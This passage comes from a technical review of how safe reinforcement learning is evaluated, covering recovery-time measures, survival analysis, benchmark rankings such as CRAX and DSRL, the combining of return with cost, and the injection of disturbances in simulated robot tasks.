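Regret also differs from excess cost in using expected costs. Policy B from the earlier comparison has 200 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, so its expected cost is only 20 and it adds nothing to the positive form of regret. Its measured excess cost, however, is about 1,750 per 100 episodes. A reported excess cost is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether $C_k$ is the cost of one episode or an average over several.

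Measuring recovery time requires a rule for when a policy counts as recovered. If one safe episode is enough, an unsafe policy that stays within the limit by luck in one episode out of five will count as recovered after five episodes on average, without having learned anything. Requiring five safe episodes in a row raises that average to about 3,900 episodes, but it also delays confirmation of a genuine recovery by four episodes.

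Other measures concern how well the agent recovers its task performance. The return after a fixed number of adaptation episodes is easy to compute, but it depends on the number chosen and doesn't account for violations. At 20 episodes, learner 2 might have the highest return of the three while still breaking the limit. A stricter measure is the amount of data the agent needs to reach a target return while staying within the limit. Staying within the limit can mean being within it when the agent reaches the target, or never exceeding it on the way. All three learners fail the second version in their first episode. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, come closer to that version by capping the number of unsafe steps the agent actually takes instead of the expected number. They want the cap to approach zero during learning.

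### When a run never recovers

Learner 3 has no recovery time, and leaving it out of the average can make an algorithm look faster when it fails more often. If the three learners are three seeds of one algorithm, the two that recovered took an average of 25 episodes. Had learner 2 also failed to recover, the average would have been 10. Entering 100 for learner 3 gives an average of 50, but that number depends on when the experiment stopped, and with a window of 1,000 episodes it would be 350.

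Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, handles this better. It treats learner 3 as *censored*, meaning that its recovery time is unknown but longer than 100 episodes. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs still unrecovered at time $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{r_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the number of runs that recover at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were unrecovered and under observation just before. At episode 10, one run of three recovers and the estimate falls to 2/3. At episode 40, one of the remaining two recovers and it falls to 1/3, where it stays. The median recovery time is 40 episodes, and the curve shows that a third of the runs had not recovered by episode 100.

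The method is most useful when runs stop at different times, for example because a second disturbance arrives. Suppose a fourth run stops this way at episode 20, while it is still over the limit. It counts among the runs under observation at episode 10 but not at episode 40, so the two estimates become 3/4 and 3/8. This is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the chance of recovery. If researchers cut off runs that look unlikely to recover, the curve will overstate how quickly runs recover.

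Cumulative excess cost can include learner 3 without any of this, although its 3,500 is only a lower bound on the eventual total.

### Recovery during ordinary training

*CSPO* has some of the most explicit recovery measures in the field. It proposes a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the agent is over the limit. The correction is weaker where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, to avoid overshooting.

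The measures use training epochs of 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes, and a run lasts 500 epochs. The average episodic cost and average return are computed for each epoch, and an epoch counts as a violation if its average cost exceeds $d = 25$.

- *Violation frequency* discards the first 30% of training and takes the fraction of the remaining 350 epochs that are violations.
- *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
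- *Reward preservation* is the return after recovery divided by the return before the violation.

If the average cost in four successive epochs is 24, 31, 28 and 23, the time to safety is 2. If the return was 3,000 before and 2,850 after, reward preservation is 0.95.

The experiments cover nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. CSPO had the shortest mean time to safety on six tasks. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual Lagrangian one, was fastest on the other three (the ant, the humanoid and the half-cheetah). Some margins were tiny. On a task where a car drives to a goal, CSPO took 4.2 epochs and APPO 4.4, and each varied by about 0.6 across seeds. The gap between CSPO and PPO-Lag was usually much larger. The table below gives the mean time to safety in epochs for five of the tasks, with the number of violating epochs in brackets.

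| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 3.1 (66) | 4.1 (116) | 7.1 (112) |
| Point robot, buttons | 3.7 (104) | 5.2 (145) | 5.1 (83) |
| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 4.6 (139) | 14.0 (122) |
| Humanoid | 4.9 (101) | 4.2 (135) | 9.7 (140) |
| Half-cheetah | 8.2 (40) | 3.2 (84) | 26.3 (110) |

(The source calls the bracketed figures numbers of violations, but they must be epochs. One method, FOCOPS, had about 215 of them on the point-goal task with a mean time to safety of 21 epochs. If these were separate violations, they would fill more than 4,600 epochs.)

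Fast recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On the ant task, CSPO and PPO-Lag were over the limit for the same number of epochs, but CSPO had roughly 24 short violations and PPO-Lag had roughly 9 long ones. On the half-cheetah, APPO recovered more than twice as fast as CSPO but was in violation for twice as many epochs. On the humanoid, CUP recovered more slowly than both APPO and CSPO but had only 36 violating epochs. Time to safety is an average over violations, so a method that violates often but briefly will score well on it.

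Reward preservation was close to 1 for most methods on most tasks, so it is hard to learn much from it. Slow recovery may inflate it, because an agent's return tends to rise during training anyway. On the ant, FOCOPS took 24 epochs to recover on average and had a reward preservation of 1.03. A ratio is also a poor choice when returns are near or below zero. If a return falls from −1 to −2, reward preservation is 2. This is a practical problem on the car button-pressing task, where CSPO had a final return of 0.70 and a Lagrangian method with a PID controller had one of −1.36.

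The main limitation here is that the tasks never change. The agent goes over the limit because of its own updates, typically because the penalty $\lambda$ lags behind the cost, and the measures show how quickly later updates correct this. A broken leg is a different problem because the agent first has to discover that its old behaviour has new consequences. These experiments don't test how quickly it does so, and an algorithm that damps its own oscillations well might still be slow to discover such a change.

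An epoch is also long in simulated time. The half-cheetah takes a step every 0.05 seconds, so APPO's 3.2 epochs are about 53 minutes of simulated running and PPO-Lag's 26.3 epochs are more than seven hours. The same three measures would work after an outside disturbance if time were measured in steps or episodes from the disturbance. They would also need a rule for violations still in progress when the run stops, because time to safety is undefined until the agent recovers.

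### Fast learning and violations along the way

*CRAX* compares learning speed with the violations that accumulate over the whole of training. Tomilin and colleagues define *reward efficiency* as the area under the learning curve, divided by the length of training and by the best final return that any constrained method reached on the task. An agent that gets close to the best return early scores near 1. Their *cumulative violation* is

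$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \big(\hat{C}(t) - d\big)_+ \, dt ,$$

where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost in evaluation episodes after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. This is average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. If one counts episodes instead of steps, the three learners in the example score 0.30, 0.08 and 1.40 over 100 episodes. The score depends on the window: over 1,000 episodes, learner 1 would fall to 0.03 without having behaved any differently after the shift. *CRAX* avoids this problem by training every method for the same number of steps.

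Tomilin and colleagues computed both measures for four methods on the easiest level of their eight tasks. P3O, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over the limit, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight. Its mean reward efficiency was 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for the PID version. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded the limit. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its average excess over training was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was within the limit.

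Violations may speed up learning somewhat, since an agent that enters forbidden regions sees more of the environment, but the effect clearly depends on the algorithm and the task. P3O learned quickly while breaking the limit, but FOCOPS had the highest reward efficiency on three tasks, including two navigation tasks, with fewer violations than P3O on each. The PID method violated the limit less than PPO-Lag on every task where either did, and its mean efficiency was only slightly lower.

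These tasks are also fixed, so the results concern learning from scratch. Their main relevance to adaptation is to show that final scores can miss earlier violations. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, all four methods ended within the limit, but three of them had exceeded it during training.

### Predicting whether an agent can keep up

All of these measures apply after the violations have happened. The method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) instead tries to predict whether a coming change will be too large for the agent to handle, and if so, restricts the agent's actions in advance.

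The method first compresses a window of recent states and actions into a vector $\hat{\kappa}_t$ that represents current conditions, such as dense or aggressive traffic. A second network forecasts this vector a short time $\Delta$ ahead. The *demand* for adaptation is the distance between the two,

$$A_t = \lVert \hat{\kappa}_{t+\Delta} - \hat{\kappa}_t \rVert .$$

Because $\Delta$ is always the same, the agent must adapt faster when the distance is greater. The method estimates the agent's *capacity* as a high quantile of the sizes of past changes after which the violation rate stayed below a tolerated level. If demand divided by capacity exceeds 1, a shield tightens its threshold for acceptable risk and replaces actions that exceed it. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward.

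Like an average over recovered runs, this estimate of capacity uses only the changes that the agent handled well. An agent that copes with one change in ten, at every size, would therefore get the same capacity as an agent that copes with all of them. A better estimate would include the failures, for instance by modelling the probability of recovery as a function of the size of the change.

Tomashevskiy tested the agents on a single simulated task in which a car merges onto a highway. Each agent trained for 20,000 steps, with ten seeds. Tomashevskiy measured the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after each change in traffic, the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after the change, and the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps.

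| Agent | First 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combined method had the lowest violation rate just after a change, about a third lower than that of the agent with no safety mechanism. However, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the shield-only agent, which did better on the other two measures.

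The measures don't isolate recovery. The traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps contains around 500 further changes. The "early" and "late" windows therefore cover much the same conditions, which would explain why the unprotected agent's rates are almost identical in both. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that further changes can fall within a window. Even in the mildest setting of a separate experiment, traffic changed about every 100 steps. Measuring recovery would require the new conditions to last longer than the window.

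Two rows of the table also conflict with the stated definitions. Apart from small effects at the end of a run, the violation rate in the worst 1,000-step window can't be lower than the average over such windows. Yet the shield-only agent has 3.4% in its worst window and 5.1% on average, and the penalty-only agent has a similar mismatch. At least one column must use a different definition from the one stated. The study also doesn't report return, so the safer agents may simply have driven more cautiously.

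*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, an earlier system with three mechanisms. The first uses the same ratio. The second adjusts safety rules, such as the minimum gap to the car in front, to current and predicted traffic. The third divides the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps and allows less cost per step when the predicted risk is high.

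LILAC+ was safer than its two baselines on the same merging task, and this time the results include reward:

| Agent | Unsafe steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed rules alone removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the remainder but reduced the reward by a further 8%. These figures come from 30 runs with ten seeds. The reported standard deviation for LILAC+ is 0.01, but whole-number counts with a mean of 1.55 have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so each run's figure is presumably an average over several episodes.

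LILAC+ also received the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car couldn't do, so its results are little evidence of how well it would work if it had to infer them. A total count of violations also doesn't show how soon they stopped after a change. Both studies are best seen as small demonstrations of an interesting idea, and the prediction of recovery is still largely untested.

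### What regret bounds promise

Theorists study the same problem through *meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so it can learn a new one quickly. They prove bounds on regret, and the kind of safety these bounds cover depends on the definitions used.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider $T$ tasks that arrive one after another. In each, a safe learning algorithm runs for $M$ steps and returns a policy $\hat{\pi}_t$. A meta-learner uses the results to choose a better starting policy for the next task. The *task-averaged constraint violation* is

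$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[J_t(\hat{\pi}_t)] - d_t\Big),$$

where $J_t$ is the expected total cost in task $t$ and $d_t$ is its limit. A matching quantity for reward averages the gap between the best safe policy and the returned one. In an idealised case, where the meta-learner receives the optimal policy after each task, both are at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^{*2}} .$$

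Here $D^{*2}$ measures how far the tasks' optimal policies are, on average, from the best common starting point. It is zero if all the tasks have the same optimal policy.

Running four times as many steps per task halves this bound. Adding tasks helps only up to a point, because the similarity of the tasks sets a floor that only more steps per task can lower. If $D^{*2}$ is 0.05, going from 100 tasks to 1,000 lowers the bound by 23%, and adding even more tasks can lower it by at most about another 6%. Khattar and colleagues also prove a version for the realistic case in which the meta-learner works with estimated policies, which adds an error term to the bound.

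The definition scores only the policy returned after $M$ steps, so it doesn't count violations the agent commits while learning. It also averages costs across tasks, so with a limit of 25, a cost of 45 in one task and 5 in another count as no violation. The bound therefore guarantees something about the average quality of the finished policies, but not that the agent will be safe while it adapts.

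Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, deal with that period directly. They require *safe exploration*, meaning that every policy the agent tries on the new task must satisfy the constraint. Subject to that, they measure *test-time reward regret*,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_k)\big]_+ ,$$

where $V$ is expected discounted reward, $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy for the new task and $\pi_k$ is the policy used in round $k$. The regret thus measures the reward an agent loses by learning cautiously.

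Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm uses a simulator to build a library of near-optimal policies for representative tasks, and one policy that is safe on all of them. On the new task, it starts from the safe policy and gradually mixes in others. With high probability it satisfies the constraint throughout and comes within about $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, using a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and to the variety of the tasks, up to logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as much data, compared with 64 times for an earlier safe method that learns from scratch, whose data requirement grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general. In a small grid world, their method learned faster than the baselines and explored safely, consistent with the theory.

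A mixture is still "safe" here only on average. It draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If the limit is 25, the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, and a candidate has an expected cost of 100, then a mixture that picks the candidate 21% of the time has an expected cost just under the limit. It would count as safe even though about one episode in five would use a policy whose expected cost is four times the limit.

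The guarantee also requires that some single policy be safe, with some margin, on every task the agent might meet. The half-cheetah with a speed limit meets this condition easily, since it can always stand still. A drone that must hold its position in wind may have no such policy if the possible winds differ enough. The new task must also come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover a kind of failure that the designers never thought to simulate.

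## Judging return and violations together

A trained agent can be safe because it does almost nothing, like the half-cheetah that stands still. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested the C-TRPO algorithm on a one-legged robot that must hop forward under a speed limit. Almost none of its episodes contained a violation, but its return was only 4.2. Their own method was just as safe and had a return of 860.

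An agent can also get the highest return by ignoring the cost limit. On the humanoid's speed-limit task in the CRAX suite, Tomilin and colleagues measured a return of 5,376 for plain PPO and 2,443 for PPO-Lag. PPO's episodic cost was 1,153, against a limit of 25.

Researchers therefore have to combine the two numbers somehow, and the way they do so often decides which method comes first.

### Ways to combine return and cost

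Four of the results that Tomilin and colleagues report for the easiest version of a block-pushing task, again with a limit of 25, make a useful example:

| Method | Return | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 64.5 | 227.7 |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| P3O | 47.7 | 26.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 26.6 | 17.6 |

The most common rule discards every method over the limit and ranks the rest by return. If $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the mean return and mean episodic cost of method $i$, the winner is

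$$\arg\max_{i\,:\,C_i \le d} R_i .$$

Here the rule selects FOCOPS. The rule's weakness is its hard cutoff at $d$. It rejects P3O for exceeding the limit by 1.7 just as it rejects PPO for exceeding it by 200, and it gives PPO-Lag no credit for staying well below. The cutoff matters a lot in practice because many constrained learners settle close to the limit. A learner whose true mean cost is exactly 25 will have a measured cost above 25 in roughly half of evaluations. On the easiest CRAX navigation task, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lag (37.2 versus 34.3), but PPO-Lag won because its cost was 24.9 and FOCOPS's was 25.1.

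Subtracting weighted cost from return, $R_i - wC_i$, removes the edge but requires choosing a weight $w$. In the block-pushing example, a weight of about 0.001 is enough to put FOCOPS ahead of PPO. On the humanoid, PPO-Lag overtakes PPO only when the weight exceeds 2.6. With a weight of 1 on both tasks, PPO would rank below FOCOPS on block-pushing but above PPO-Lag on the humanoid, despite its cost of 1,153 there.

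Some policies also never score highest, whatever the weight. Suppose three policies have returns of 0, 40 and 100 and costs of 0, 25 and 50. With a cost limit of 25, the policy that earns 40 is the best. But it beats the policy that earns 0 only if $w$ is below 1.6, and it beats the policy that earns 100 only if $w$ is above 2.4.

A *Pareto front* compares policies on return and cost without a weight. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one, and the front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. FOCOPS dominates P3O in the table, which leaves PPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Lag. Plotting these three shows that PPO's extra 0.2 of return comes with 203 more units of cost. However, the front doesn't rank the policies on it, and it often includes a do-nothing policy. In the hardest version of another CRAX task, a six-legged robot has to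 walk without putting four of its feet down. CRPO, which alternates between updates that raise return and updates that reduce cost, earned a return of 0.0 but is still on the front because its cost of 1.1 was the lowest of any method.

Researchers can also train the same method at several cost limits and plot the results. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Return fell much more when they tightened the limit from 25 to 15 than it rose when they loosened it from 25 to 35. A single result at 25 could not have shown this. The drawbacks are the extra training and the risk that researchers then average the results back into a single number.

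### Normalised scores and what averages hide

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did exactly that. Their benchmark, DSRL, is for *offline* learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data and never acts in the environment during training. It has 38 tasks from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Returns and costs have different scales on different tasks, so they normalised both:

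$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{d},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. (The published formulas also multiply the return by 100 and add a small constant that prevents division by zero.) A normalised cost of 2 means twice the limit. A method passes if its normalised cost is at most 1, and return matters only among methods that pass.

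Papers from late 2026 still use this rule, including *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a cost strictly below 1. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) is more informative because it reports raw returns and costs with 95% confidence intervals, but it also passes any method whose mean cost is within the limit.

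However, the limits used to normalise the costs have changed. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, Liu and colleagues averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40, while Keswani and colleagues used a limit of 5. In one of these tasks, a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded data and ignores the limit, had a normalised cost of 4.9 on this task in 2023 and 19.45 in 2026. These convert to raw costs of about 84 and 97, so most of the apparent fourfold increase comes from the stricter limit.

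Averaging over limits can also pass an agent that does not adapt to them. An agent whose cost is always 15 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, which passes, even though the agent exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Averaging over tasks causes the same problem. Keswani and colleagues evaluated an earlier method, LSPC, on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. Its normalised cost was 2.06 on a task where a car drives along a corridor, about twice the limit of 1. On the other seven tasks it was between 0 and 0.29, so the average was 0.32, which looks safe. If a method has zero cost on all but one of $n$ tasks, its cost on the remaining task can reach $n$ times the limit before the average exceeds 1.

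An average cost can mislead even the people who ran the experiment. Liu and colleagues wrote that behaviour cloning trained only on safe trajectories kept its cost below the limit on all tasks. Its normalised cost averaged 0.75 over the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but their full results show it over the limit on four of them, with a cost of 3.38 on the worst. Counting the tasks on which a method stays within the limit avoids this problem. *DexDICE* (2026) reports both the average and the count. Its method was within the limit on average in all three simulators, but on only 31 of the 38 individual tasks.

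Agents that have learned nothing useful can also meet the pass rule. CPQ, a method that penalises unsafe actions when it estimates their value, passed all nine driving tasks in the tests by Keswani and colleagues. Its normalised return was between −0.08 and −0.04, below that of the worst recorded drive on every task. Its car probably hardly moved. On the task with the circling four-legged robot, CPQ's return and cost were both 0.00. Failure to learn can keep costs low in continual tasks too. Publishing the score of a do-nothing policy for every task would be a simple safeguard, since a method that can't clearly beat it hasn't learned the task.

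### The CRAX league table

Tomilin and colleagues ranked eight methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method wins one of these 24 comparisons if it has the highest return among the methods with a cost below 25. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the other two follow from their results for each task. (PPOCost trains on reward minus cost, and PPOSauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost budget is left.)

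| Method | Within the limit | Wins | Wins if costs up to 31.25 are allowed | Average share of the best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 96% | 2 | 0 | 57% |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 6 | 42% |
| PPO with PID | 79% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 6 | 56% |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 7 | 32% |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 | 1 | 41% |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| PPO | 12% | 2 | 2 | 13% |

P3O has the most wins, but it exceeded the limit in 7 of the 24 comparisons. PPO-Lag exceeded it only once but rarely had the highest return. Even PPO won twice, on tasks where the limit was loose enough that the agent could run at full effort without exceeding it.

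One reasonable change is to consider only methods that met the limit in at least 80% of comparisons. Only FOCOPS and PPO-Lag then qualify, and FOCOPS leads by 6 wins to 2. Raising the threshold to 90% would leave only PPO-Lag.

Another is to tolerate small violations, for example by allowing costs up to a quarter above the limit. P3O then loses two wins, even though its seven failures had costs of only 25.2 to 29.0, because the other methods' small violations are allowed too. CRPO takes the lead with 7 wins, although it broke the original limit in 10 of the 24 comparisons.

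Counting wins also leaves out how close the other methods came. The last column instead shows each method's average score, where a score is the method's return divided by the best return within the limit, or zero if the method exceeded the limit. PPO-Lag comes first, just ahead of P3O. This average excludes the hardest version of the six-legged robot's task, where no method within the limit earned more than 0.1. P3O earned that 0.1, so including the task would give it a score of 100% there and put it in the lead, 58% to 55%. The same return counts as one of P3O's eight wins in the published table.

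Four methods can each come first under a defensible rule, and rankings also depend on training settings. Results for individual tasks are more useful than overall totals. FOCOPS came first on all three versions of the block-pushing task, but on the easiest version of a task where a two-legged robot steps around hazards, it earned 877, against 9,137 for P3O. Someone building a robot that pushes things around obstacles has good reason to start with FOCOPS, whatever its overall rank.

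### Counting only violation-free episodes

If any violation would be a catastrophe, the mean cost is the wrong thing to combine with return. Wagner and colleagues use two other measures for this case. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$,

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

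An episode with a single unsafe step adds nothing to either sum.

Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, is a trust-region method. At each update it estimates the largest reduction in cost available within the trust region, requires a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise return. They compared it with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, and set the cost limit of the existing algorithms to zero. These are some of the results for a robot that has to reach goals among hazards:

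| Method | Return | Mean cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 68% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 1.3 | 47% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | −2.2 | 88% |

SB-TRPO offers a sensible compromise here, but it is far from meeting a hard constraint. Although its mean cost of 18 is below the usual limit of 25, about a third of its episodes contained a violation. No algorithm kept more than 88% of its episodes free of violations on this task, and the two safest in the table had negative returns, which here generally means that the agent moved away from the goal.

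The existing algorithms do badly partly because they were designed to control average cost. On the hopping task, PPO-Lag's mean cost was only 2.9, but 42% of its episodes contained a violation. With a limit of zero, cost can never be below the limit, so PPO-Lag's penalty $\lambda$ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. CPO and C-TRPO switch to a recovery mode that ignores reward whenever they are over the limit. Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of these algorithms' updates on two tasks and found that most were at right angles to the direction that would have raised return, or pointed partly against it.

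The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older algorithms, which ran with default settings at a limit they were not tuned for. Wagner and colleagues repeated part of it with a limit of 15. On the goal task, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88% to 66%, close to SB-TRPO on both measures. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, the same change cut C-TRPO's safety probability from 97% to less than 1%. A positive limit can therefore be a useful training setting even when the real requirement is zero, but the right value varies a lot between tasks. Wagner and colleagues see this variation as a reason to avoid positive limits, because they think a requirement shouldn't also be a setting that needs tuning.

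Safe reward counts unsafe episodes as zero. This is a defect when returns are negative, because an agent that is doing badly can improve its score by acting unsafely. On a pushing task, for example, PPO-Lag had a return of −0.47 but a safe reward of −0.29.

For the same reason, safe reward depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 10 to the return of every episode in the goal task would not change how the agents rank on return, but it would raise each agent's safe reward by 10 times its safety probability. SB-TRPO would then score 8.4, C-TRPO 6.6 and FOCOPS 5.6, so FOCOPS would fall from first of the three to last.

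Wagner and colleagues limit these problems by reporting safety probability alongside safe reward. They also mark a safe reward as the best on a task only if the method's safety probability is at least 50%. This rule sensibly excludes reckless agents, but 50% is a strange threshold for a constraint that should never be violated.

### A pass mark or a curve

A hard pass mark is easiest to justify when the limit comes from outside the experiment, as with a legal speed limit. The user then needs to know whether a policy complies, and extra return can't make up for a violation. Liu and colleagues put safety ahead of reward for this reason. With a trade-off curve, someone still has to choose a point, and may choose badly under pressure to deliver performance.

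In most benchmarks, though, the cost limit doesn't come from a real requirement. If the benchmark sets it at 25, a user whose own limit is 5 learns little from an agent that passes. A curve of return over several limits would be much more useful to that user. It would also show how much return rises when the limit is relaxed slightly.

A pass mark of zero violations avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it isn't very informative when every method fails. On the harder navigation tasks, none of Wagner and colleagues' methods came close to zero violations, and they ended up plotting a trade-off. As they raised the required cost reduction from 60% to 90%, safety probability rose and reward fell along a nearly straight line.

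The curve seems clearly better for comparing algorithms, with results shown separately for each task and a do-nothing policy marked on it. A pass mark is hard to avoid when approving a particular policy, but it should use the measure that matches the harm and leave a margin for measurement error, so that 24.9 and 25.1 don't lead to opposite verdicts. The main practical objection to curves has been the computing they need, but faster simulators have weakened that objection. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their whole evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor, so repeating it at five limits would take about ten weeks.

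## Choosing the type, distribution and timing of disturbances

A policy's return and cost depend on the conditions it runs under. An experimenter adding a disturbance has to decide where it enters, how large it can get, how often each size occurs and how long it lasts. Any of these choices can raise the same policy's violation rate from near zero to near 100%.

### Where a disturbance enters

Action disturbances represent worn gears, a low battery or a badly calibrated motor, and observation disturbances represent noisy, biased or failed sensors. Changes to physical parameters such as mass or friction represent a heavier load, a wet floor, or errors in the simulator designers' measurements of the robot. External forces represent gusts of wind, shoves and collisions.

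*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays in sensing and acting to this list. The library contains 17 algorithms designed to withstand disturbances, along with a shared set of tests. Delay reduced a hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because the robot falls over when it corrects its balance too late.

The effect of a disturbance can also depend on whether it is applied before or after the simulator clips the policy's action to the allowed range. If a policy requests a torque of 1.5 from a motor whose maximum is 1, subtracting 0.2 before clipping changes nothing, because the remaining 1.3 is still clipped to 1. Subtracting 0.2 after clipping reduces the torque to 0.8. Chen and colleagues test both versions.

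### How two suites inject disturbances

Yuan and colleagues' safe-control-gym, which dates from 2021, offers three shapes of disturbance for actions and observations. *White noise* is a new random value at every time step, a *step* is a constant offset that starts at some moment and stays, and an *impulse* is a brief push. Outside forces can be scripted or come from a second agent that learns to disrupt the first. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still judged safe-control-gym the most suitable benchmark for methods using those functions, partly because of its disturbances.

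*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) gives the clearest result on disturbance size. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while a constant extra force acted on the cart. PPO's reward barely changed until the force exceeded about 5 newtons, then dropped sharply as the agent could no longer balance the pole. A test that stopped at 4 newtons would have shown almost no effect.

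Glossop measured reward and did not consider constraints. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, used the same suite to measure safety. The table gives the proportion of constraint violations (presumably per step) for four existing algorithms that steered a simulated drone along a path.

| Algorithm | Observation noise | Push on the actions | Changed physical parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
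| PPO-Lag | 48% | 81% | 58% |
| CUP | 4% | 37% | 12% |
| CPPO | 77% | 72% | 73% |
| RAMU | 5% | 53% | 31% |

CUP and RAMU look equally safe under observation noise but not under the other two disturbances. There is no known way to match the size of a push to an amount of sensor noise, so the columns don't show that pushes are inherently more dangerous than noise. With the same PPO-Lag method, observation noise caused the most violations in the cart-pole task.

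In Robust-Gymnasium, a user can apply each disturbance at every step, once per episode or at intervals. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues disturbed the actions of a four-legged robot every 50 steps, at sizes of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Larger disturbances reduced PPO's reward more. In another experiment, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 quickly reduced PPO's reward on the half-cheetah, especially if the agent had trained without noise.

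Another experiment tested two constrained learners, CRPO and the related PCRPO, on a two-legged walker, with noise of standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 added to either the actions or the cost signal that the learner receives. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, but PCRPO did better with the noise than without it, so a larger disturbance doesn't always mean a worse result.

Chen and colleagues built on Robust-Gymnasium's random disturbances. They sorted 220 disturbance settings into four levels of severity and compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones across many tasks. On a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as severity increased.

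These scores measure return, so a high score doesn't rule out a safety failure. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under conditions outside its training range, two of the algorithms in the same study had about the same success rate (99.6% for one of them). The algorithm built for safety stayed within its cost budget for joint limits in 84% of episodes, while the other exceeded its budget in every episode.

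### One policy, five violation rates

Suppose a disturbance $w$ lies between −1 and 1, and a policy is safe whenever $|w|$ is at most 0.9. If $v(w)$ is the probability of a violation at a given $w$ and $p(w)$ is the density from which the experimenter draws $w$, the violation rate is

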